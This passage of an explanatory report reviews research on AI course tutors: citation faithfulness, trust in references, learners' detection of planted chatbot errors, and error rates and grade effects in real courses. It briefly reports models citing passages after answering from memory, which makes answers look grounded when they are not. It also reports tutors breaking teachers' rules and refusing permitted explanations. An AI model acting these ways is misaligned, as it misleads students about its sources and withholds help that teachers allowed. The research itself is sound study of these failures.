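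A course tutor has an easier task than these systems because it works from a few short passages on one subject. But even good support from the cited passages would not show that its answers are right. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between accuracy and support from the cited pages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% and got 94% right. Across the study's six chatbots, the correlation between citing sources and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

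### Citing a source after deciding on the answer

A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from that training and then cite whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The passage may fully support the answer, in which case the student sees nothing wrong, or it may be about something unrelated, such as Berlin's nightlife.

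The researchers tested for this behaviour in Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere had trained to cite sources. The model answered factual questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage it hadn't cited for them, and asked again. A model that relies on the meaning of its sources should ignore those words. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it came from a random document.

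Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller 2024 model, and added a control with no planted words:

effect = P(cites the passage with planted words) − P(cites it without them)

The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The model cited the altered versions of these passages somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, but the control rate was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citation. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. The planted words attracted a citation to these passages in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and in 3% on a set based on web pages.

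In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The test could detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. A developer who wants faithful citations probably has to reward them directly.

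Both experiments show that matching words can determine where a citation goes. They are weaker evidence that the model formed the original answer from memory, because the planted words could also be mistaken for real evidence. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming this would require examining the model's internal workings.

A cited page that supports the sentence is useful to a student even if the model never relied on it. Post-rationalization is a bigger problem for the course team, because it can make a tutor that answers from memory appear to follow the textbook. Altering facts in the textbook, as Zheng and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the tutor follows it.

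### Do references raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant search results or random links from other people's questions.

On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After the researchers controlled for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.394 points and random links reduced it by 0.268, leaving a small net gain of 0.126 points for random links. The paper doesn't report a direct test of random links against no links across all answers.

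Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. A check meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so even these people may not have read the source. Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt, so checking may not be why their trust was lower. Their trust in later answers didn't change noticeably after a check, even when the link was random.

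In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to questions about policy and other public issues. Reference links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, so it may depend heavily on the subject. Invented links may have increased trust more than Ding and colleagues' random ones because they looked relevant.

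People seem to respond to a citation's relevance in some settings but not in others. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users chose between pairs of AI answers, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with an answer being chosen (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations, and penalised those whose citations didn't match the reference list, which they could spot without opening a source.

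Few people open the sources in everyday use either. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 US adults in 2025. People clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to findings quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found higher engagement in a user study, though still below 25% on every platform. With ChatGPT, participants hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

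Students preparing for an exam may check citations more often than someone looking up a fact. But they may check less when the tutor uses their own lecturer's materials, which users of NeuroBot TA said they trusted. A course team shouldn't assume that students will find the citation errors.

### Making sources easier to check

A student given a link to a 40-page chapter still has to find the claim in it. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 90 seconds and that reading a short excerpt takes 10. Checking the six citations in the five-sentence answer above would then take nine minutes with links and one minute with excerpts. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily than whole web pages.

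A tutor could show the exact sentence from the textbook, the page number and a link to the full page. Software can rule out invented quotations by checking them against the book, but this check can't show whether a real quotation supports the answer. A quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. If page 41 begins "In this chapter, a trapezoid has exactly one pair of parallel sides" and the tutor drops the first three words, the student won't know that a later chapter uses another definition.

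Checking each claim separately would help with answers that combine several facts. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that does this for medical answers and traces each claim to its source. In the geometry answer, such a system could flag the area formula before the student relied on the citation next to it.

There is less evidence on how people use these displays. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) presented several designs in interviews, including panels that show excerpts from the cited page when a user clicks a citation. Interviews can show what people like, but not whether excerpts help them catch unsupported answers. People hover over citations more often than they click them, which suggests that they prefer a quick look to opening a page, so an excerpt that appears on hover may reach more students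 than a link. Colour-coding the text by the model's confidence is a poor substitute because it doesn't show readers where to check a claim. In Li and Aral's experiment, it also lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence text as well as doubtful text.

A course team could test whether excerpts help students notice bad citations by giving excerpts to half of a class and ordinary links to the other half. The team could include a few citations that don't support their sentences, count how many each group reports, and tell students about them afterwards.

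## Whether learners notice mistakes, and what mistakes cost them

Students mostly ask a tutor about things they don't yet understand, so it is hard for them to catch its mistakes. A student who asks whether a parallelogram is a trapezoid and gets the wrong answer has little reason to doubt it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often learners catch such errors when they have both the means and a reason to check.

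### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, put it in a learning environment similar to Coursera's, and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook or a web search. They could report a problem by clicking a button under any response, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

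Learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a control group whose chatbot made no errors.

Participants used the faulty chatbot during practice, so part of the gap in practice scores may come from copying its wrong answers. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a learner's belief in their own ability. The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the results, although the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effect of the errors. They also chose errors that concerned the topic participants were practising. A real tutor's mistakes will often matter less to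 the task, and good tutors may make far fewer.

Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot was right because the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, so the extra trust people place in answers with references may also lead them to miss errors.

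### Who is most at risk

Errors lowered practice scores more for women and for participants with less prior knowledge of statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that students first learn a concept without chatbots and use them later, for example when preparing for a test (Stevens News). That would protect beginners from errors, but it would also withhold the chatbot from the students who most need help.

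Knowing a subject doesn't fully protect people from an AI's mistakes. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Six of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made better decisions overall (a correlation of 0.37), mainly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. Their self-rated knowledge was not significantly linked to how many bad suggestions they accepted, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a modest effect.

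The students who accepted more bad suggestions trusted the assistant more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44) and were more satisfied with it. They may have accepted the suggestions because they trusted the assistant, or trusted it because they never found out it was wrong. Either way, a high satisfaction score in a course survey is weak evidence that a tutor is accurate.

Teaching experience helps somewhat when an AI suggestion is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made judgements about tutoring, some with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, human tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for participants recruited online. Both groups did better on these questions without AI suggestions.

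### Judging answers one at a time

Students catch more errors when they have to accept or reject each answer. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the answers were wrong. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students at Duke University whether four solutions by GPT-5.1, a late 2025 model, were correct, and two were wrong.

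| Study | Task | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learn statistics and report any problem with the chatbot | about 15% | – |
| Puppart and Aru | Solve puzzles, using or ignoring each ChatGPT answer | 47.9% | 28.5% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Decide whether each GPT-5.1 solution is correct | 92.1% | 21.1% |

The Duke students did far better than the others, probably for several reasons. They had taken or were taking a course in the subject, and they had only four short solutions to check. They also had to look for errors, whereas a student doing an assignment is trying to finish it. They had volunteered in response to a flyer or an email, so they may have been unusually interested or confident. They rejected a right solution 16 times and accepted a wrong one six times, although Deutsch and Oca conclude from the study that engineering students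 don't reliably detect wrong solutions.

This also affects how to interpret the finding that students who used AI more often scored worse (a correlation of −0.36). That score counted all four judgements, and most mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so heavy users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

The two wrong solutions came from questions that GPT-5.1 answered with the same wrong option in most of 100 attempts. A student who asked the tutor again would usually have received the same mistake, and a system that abstains when two answers disagree would often still have given the student the wrong answer.

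The Estonian pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers, including some with obvious flaws. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still used its answer. Pupils who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

Pupils also usually failed to correct the errors they spotted. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose from four other options, one of which was right. They chose the right one 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given about 25%. So a student who notices that a tutor's answer is wrong can still get the problem wrong, unless they have a textbook or a teacher to turn to.

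### Lessons about AI and warnings

Puppart and Aru also tested whether a short lesson would help. About half of the pupils read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. On average, they spent about four minutes on it. The others read only a general introduction.

| | General introduction | Lesson on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
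| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but with 36 pupils the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The increase in rejected right answers was significant. If these rates held for a tutor that gave 10 wrong answers in 100, the lesson would stop students accepting 0.7 wrong answers and make them reject 16 more right ones. Real students would probably be less suspicious of such a tutor than of one that is wrong half the time, but the calculation shows how general distrust can lead students to reject many right answers for each wrong one they avoid.

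A more specific lesson could tell students which kinds of question a model gets wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found that people who learned these patterns got better at predicting a model's failures, but their accuracy when working with the model did not improve. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly decide not to use a model's answer and still be unable to solve the problem, much as the Estonian pupils were.

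Better models also have fewer weak skills to warn users about. The researchers looked for school maths skills on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors on a set of 4,900 problems. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. The rest of GPT-4o's errors were spread over skills it usually got right, so telling users not to use it for those skills would do more harm than good.

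A standing warning is easier to provide than a lesson, and many products already have one. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested warnings in a university databases course with a tutor built on GPT-4. The 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often handled the question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising. Yet their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

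The tutor ended each response to some students with a reminder to check its accuracy. These students lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the reminder may have helped a little. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect could wear off as students get used to it. Some students disliked being responsible for checking answers. They wanted the tutor to be reliable, or at least to cite the course materials so that they could verify an answer more easily.

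A warning can also change behaviour without leading to any checking. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo, who learned algebra with a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some read that the fox "can make mistakes", while the rest read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors. Asking the same fox for another hint is a weak way to check the last one. The fox's hints were always right, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch a wrong one.

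### Two chatbots designed for doubt

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the group behind the statistics experiment next tested two changed versions of the chatbot, one that gave shorter responses and one that always expressed uncertainty (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). Both changes addressed known weaknesses in how people read AI answers. In an earlier experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), people had more confidence in longer explanations than in shorter ones, and less confidence in answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure".

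The shorter responses helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This makes sense because a reader can find a gap in an argument without knowing the subject, and gaps are easier to see in a shorter answer. But the shorter responses didn't lead learners to use other resources more. Learners still need those resources to check facts, because a wrong fact in a short answer looks no different from a right one.

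The uncertain chatbot led learners to adopt fewer wrong responses, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal has to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged. If a chatbot expresses doubt about every answer, learners can't tell which ones to check. In the UC Irvine experiment, the wording followed the model's confidence, which is more useful if that confidence is lower when the model is likely to be wrong. A retrieval tutor could also warn learners only about answers that no passage supports, though this would miss errors that come from the passages.

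### Fewer errors or better detection

A course team with limited time can work on the tutor's accuracy or on its students' ability to catch mistakes. If the tutor gives N answers, a share e of them are wrong and learners catch a share d of the wrong ones, then

unnoticed errors = N · e · (1 − d)

The following illustration starts from 10 wrong answers in 100 and the 15% detection rate from the statistics experiment. The error rate is invented.

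| | Wrong answers | Share caught | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 15% | 8.5 |
| Detection doubles | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Error rate halves | 5 | 15% | 4.25 |
| Error rate halves, and nobody catches anything | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |

Halving the error rate leaves fewer unnoticed errors than doubling the share of errors that learners catch. To get the same result without reducing the error rate, learners would have to catch 57.5% of the errors, almost four times the share they caught in the experiment. Doubling the share caught leaves fewer unnoticed errors only when learners already catch more than a third of them, as the Duke students did.

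The last row matters because learners may become less careful as a tutor improves. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, a student who checks every answer finds an error about once every 10 checks. If only one in 100 were wrong, most students would understandably stop checking. Even if they did, halving the error rate would still work better than doubling detection in this example.

Some errors do more harm than others, but the formula counts them all equally. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing ones that "silently" teach them something false. In one case, the feedback mentioned birds and fish when the question was about owning dogs or cats. Few students would believe that error, though it would waste their time. In eight other cases, the feedback treated an ordinal variable,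 whose categories have an order, as if they had none. A student could repeat that mistake in the next exam. A team that removes only the obvious errors will improve its error rate without preventing much of the harm.

### When finding an error teaches something

Some researchers reply that wrong answers can be useful, because a student who works out why an answer is wrong has to think about the subject. The strongest support comes from *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomised trial that Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented in 2025. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems, with AI-generated feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, depending on their group. A fourth group got no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

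Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained more than the group without feedback. The learners with only wrong feedback were more confused and spent more time on the task than those without any, and they rated the feedback as less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and learned by working through them. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

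Feedback that is wrong half the time is closer to what a real tutor gives, and the group that received it showed no statistically significant gain. One explanation is that learners soon notice when a tutor is always wrong but keep trusting one that is often right. The trial doesn't establish this, because a significant gain in one group and not in another doesn't mean the two groups differ. It also measured learning only in the short term, on questions learners had already seen.

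Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, found a similar but smaller benefit. After practising school maths, participants who had seen explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers did better on new questions than those who had seen only the correct answers, but worse than those who had seen correct explanations. A flawed explanation can still show a sound method, so learners could have gained without noticing the errors.

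Students have to look for mistakes when finding them is the assignment. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, tried this with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. On the hardest exercise of each assignment, half of the students solved the problem and the other half graded ChatGPT-4o's solution, identifying any bug and deciding whether it was serious. The groups switched roles after the midterm. The researchers chose problems that the model usually got wrong.

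The two groups did equally well in the exams, within the margin of error. One question in the final exam required the same idea as an earlier exercise. Students who had graded the AI's solution to that exercise averaged 5.4 points out of 15, and those who had solved it themselves averaged 5.8. Looking for errors was therefore a reasonable substitute for solving one problem per assignment, but students did not learn more from it. Dickey and colleagues think students need more guidance, such as prompts to name the first invalid step, explain why it fails and propose a correction. They cite earlier research in which wrong examples improved understanding, usually when students compared them with correct ones and had to explain the difference.

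The evidence supports teaching with errors when students know an answer may be wrong, know enough to examine it, and have a correct version to compare it with. In the geometry course, a lecturer could show the class an AI tutor's claim that a parallelogram is a trapezoid alongside the textbook's definition and ask which step is wrong. A student who reads the same claim alone the night before an exam doesn't have that support.

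## How reliable tutors are in real courses

Experiments with planted errors show how learners respond to a tutor's mistakes, but researchers have to read conversations from real courses to find out how often a working tutor makes them. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with chatbots that 85 educators had built on Playlab, a non-profit platform where teachers set up a chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language.

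### What goes wrong in teachers' own chatbots

The educators worked in higher education and built the chatbots as part of a training programme. The error analysis covers the 35 chatbots that reached their intended users, who were mostly students. These users held 900 conversations with the chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. Thirty-two of the chatbots (91%) had at least one reference file attached, such as a syllabus, rubric or textbook. When the researchers exported the data, 30 chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models, though older models may have written some of the earlier replies.

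Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure. Seven of them concern facts and the limits that the teacher had set:

| Failure | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the teacher's rules | Writes a full essay draft although the teacher forbade it | 16.6% |
| Incorrect content | Gives the derivative of x³ as 3x | 10.1% |
| Incomplete content | Explains photosynthesis without mentioning light | 10% or less |
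| Contradicting itself | States that mitosis produces two cells, and later four | 10% or less |
| Ungrounded content | Grades an essay by general criteria instead of the attached rubric | 10% or less |
| Drifting off task | Recommends video games in a chemistry session | 10% or less |
| Refusing too much | Declines to explain a p-value although the teacher allowed it | 10% or less |

The most common failure was skipping a step the teacher had required, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary. This happened in 53.8% of conversations, more than five times as many as contained incorrect content, though a missing summary usually does less harm than a false statement.

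The judge agreed closely with the researchers' own labels on 45 test conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But at a rate of 10%, only four or five of those conversations would contain incorrect content, so this barely tested whether the judge recognises false statements. The researchers compared conversations with the teachers' instructions but don't say whether the judge could also read the attached files. If it couldn't, it would miss a wrong but plausible due date, and the true rates of incorrect and ungrounded content would be higher.

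The researchers then wrote a "harness", a set of extra instructions that leaves the teacher's own instructions unchanged. With the harness, the chatbot introduces itself, receives a list of what the teacher expects students to do, and gets a reminder about six common failures before every reply. The researchers tested it by having 200 college students each play a student for at least three minutes with one of the ten most-used chatbots. A randomly chosen half used the version with the harness.

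| Failure | Original chatbots | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Too many questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Breaking the teacher's rules | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Full answer before the student has tried | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Retrieval played no part in the drop in incorrect content. According to the paper's appendix, the chatbots in both groups received the names of the attached files but none of their contents. The harness included an instruction to keep claims within the available evidence and admit uncertainty, so it probably reduced errors by making the chatbots guess less. A student who asks for a due date is better off with "I can't confirm that" than with the wrong date, but still has to look it up.

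The experiment may overstate the benefit. The harness's reminders described the same six failures the judge checked for, and the participants were playing a role instead of doing their own coursework. The last row also shows a drawback. Early answers, which the reminders did not cover, became more common.

### When the tutor already has the answer

Some tutors work from a question and a solution that someone has checked in advance. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested one with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a maths question wrong on Eedi's platform, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, LearnLM drafted the messages using the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced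 each draft before the pupil saw it.

The supervising tutors accepted 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and changed only a character or two, usually an emoji, in another 2%. About 44% of edits adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was losing patience with LearnLM's questions, and about 20% adjusted the tone. The tutors found only five factual errors, or 0.1% of drafts.

They found those errors by reviewing the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor approved without noticing. LearnLM's teaching style also helps keep the error rate low, because a message such as "How did you get that answer?" contains no factual claim.

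*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reports far more errors from GPT-4, a 2023 model, even though it had the lecturer's solutions. In January 2024, 70 students at LMU Munich took a mock statistics exam, and GPT-4 commented on their answers. A researcher who also grades the real exam read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything that might mislead a first-semester student. A colleague then checked the flags, and the final count was 167 comments with an error (7.0%).

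About 11% of the comments on wrong answers, where students most needed help, contained an error, compared with 2.6% of those on right answers. Two of the 38 questions accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one, the exam had introduced a new table, but the model kept using the old one. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, but the model treated it as the number of children.

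The model made mistakes even when it had the solution. In 14 comments on a chi-squared calculation, it showed the lecturer's formula but explained a different, equally valid method. In ten other comments, it rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the solution was written as 30 cents. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and a lecturer could catch many of them by testing a few sample answers to each question before students use the system.

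### Retrieval tutors outside the laboratory

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied a retrieval tutor built on GPT-4 in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines. They sampled 200 conversations per course from the spring 2024 semester and checked the responses by hand. They judged 92.3% correct and helpful, 5.5% irrelevant or unhelpful, and 2.2% erroneous. Nearly half of the erroneous responses contained calculation mistakes, which retrieval can't prevent because the textbook doesn't contain the result of a student's particular calculation. The researchers had built the system they were grading.

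A tutor that works well in one course may do worse in another. Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, designed a retrieval tutor at Abertay University in Dundee for a master's course in machine learning, then extended it to an undergraduate course in data structures and a master's course in psychology. They tested it on 660 questions across the three courses. Faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, fell from 0.69 to 0.50 as the courses became less like the original.

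The researchers suspect that the instructions for writing answers were still too specific to the original subject. The search seemed to work about equally well in all three courses, where the retrieved passages scored 0.88 to 0.90 for relevance. But the researchers had no reference answers written by people, so they measured relevance against the tutor's own answers. If the search returned the wrong page and the tutor based its answer on that page, the page could still count as relevant. The first classroom trial had only eight students, too few to estimate an error rate.

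### Why these error rates can't be ranked

| Evaluation | Unit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EduWild* | A conversation | Incorrect content, according to a model | 10.1% |
| LearnLM and Eedi | A draft message | A factual error among the drafts that tutors changed | 0.1% |
| Statistics exam | A comment on one answer | Anything that might mislead a beginner | 7.0% |
| Colorado School of Mines | A response | Erroneous content, according to the developers | 2.2% |
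| LEA | A claim | No support in the retrieved passages | 31–50% |

The unit alone can change the order. If each reply has a probability p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the share of conversations with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of replies. Students in *EduWild* typically sent three messages per conversation. With n = 3, a rate of 10.1% per conversation corresponds to about 3.5% per reply, which is half the rate in the statistics exam instead of well above it. Counting by student would make the exam look much worse. Each student received about 34 comments, so at 7% per comment, 91% of students would see at least one error. The actual average was 2.4 faulty comments per student. If students caught only 15% of them, as in the statistics experiment with planted errors, they would miss about two each.

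The other differences are harder to correct for. LEA's figures measure groundedness rather than correctness, so they aren't error rates. The strict grader in Munich flagged explanations that a reviewer elsewhere might have passed. The tutors also used different models for different tasks, and LearnLM had notes on the exact misconception it was addressing. The table leaves out the CourseChat audit by Shapiro and Lindemann, which was not designed to estimate an error rate.

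### The Maryland trial

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that students learn. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a tutor's effect on grades at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. The tutor combined GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with retrieval from course documents that each instructor had selected. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to offer it, while the others taught the same or similar courses without it.

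Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely students' results are spread), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD and statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD among sections of the same course. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

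But only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those users had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such light use could hardly have caused such large effects. A simple calculation supports this. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, then

effect on each user = effect on the class / share of students who used it

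With 15% use, users' grades would have to fall by 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD and their participation by 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 SD. A 6 SD drop would put an average student below practically everyone else.

So either the tutor also affected students who didn't use it, or much of the difference had another cause. Offering an official AI tutor may have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which the trial could not control. Chance differences between instructors could also matter, because the researchers randomised instructors instead of students. One instructor may grade more strictly or assign fewer online quizzes than another. With classes of m students, the trial is roughly as informative as one that randomised this many students individually:

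N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of students and ρ is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. There were about 79 students per instructor. If ρ were 0.1, an invented but plausible value, the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent students. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of the variation between instructors, but not the effect of an individual instructor's habits.

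The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring as guided practice. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The tutor gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the semester. The university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has put a wider release on hold.

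Low use is a common problem, but teachers can influence it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial. The study followed 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Their teachers assigned the problems, and half of the students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. More motivated students may have practised more, so the study doesn't show that the tutor caused the difference.

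### Trials with the correct answer in the prompt

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and co-authors tested two versions of GPT-4 with high school maths students. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers. According to the summary in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), students who practised with the ordinary chatbot learned less than those who used a textbook and notes. Students who practised with the second version learned about as much as the textbook group. Because the second version had both the solutions and the instruction to give hints, the experiment can't show which of the two prevented the harm.

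Asher and colleagues came closer to separating them in their own experiment. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a yard with a 10-foot gate. After each attempt, participants saw one of the following, depending on their group:

- the correct equation
- the equation with a general explanation
- the equation with the general explanation and, after a mistake, an explanation of their specific error
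- a chat with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the correct equation but asked questions to help them find it

Participants in the chat group scored 0.24 SD higher on a later test of similar questions than those in the two explanation groups. They resolved 64% of their errors during the chats. The personalised explanations had no detectable benefit over the general one, and neither kind was reliably better than the correct equation alone. Since every group had correct information in some form, the gain probably came from how the tutor used it. However, the chats took nearly twice as long, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have gained as much by spending the extra time on more practice problems.

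Other experiments kept the AI tool the same and changed how learners used it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with an AI assistant or with lecture slides alone. On a test taken without AI, students who followed a structured prompting method scored 0.86 SD higher than the slides-only group, and those who used the assistant freely scored 0.09 SD higher. With about 32 students per group, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, so the true benefit of guidance could be much smaller. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools where all students had an AI tutor. Students whose practice problems adapted to their performance did better in the final exam than those who worked through a fixed sequence.

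Results in schools have been modest when students could ignore the tutor. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, where test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Eedi's platform instead started a chat as soon as a pupil got a question wrong. After a chat with LearnLM under human supervision, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The advantage over human tutors was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, and it reflects the combined performance of the model and its human supervisor.

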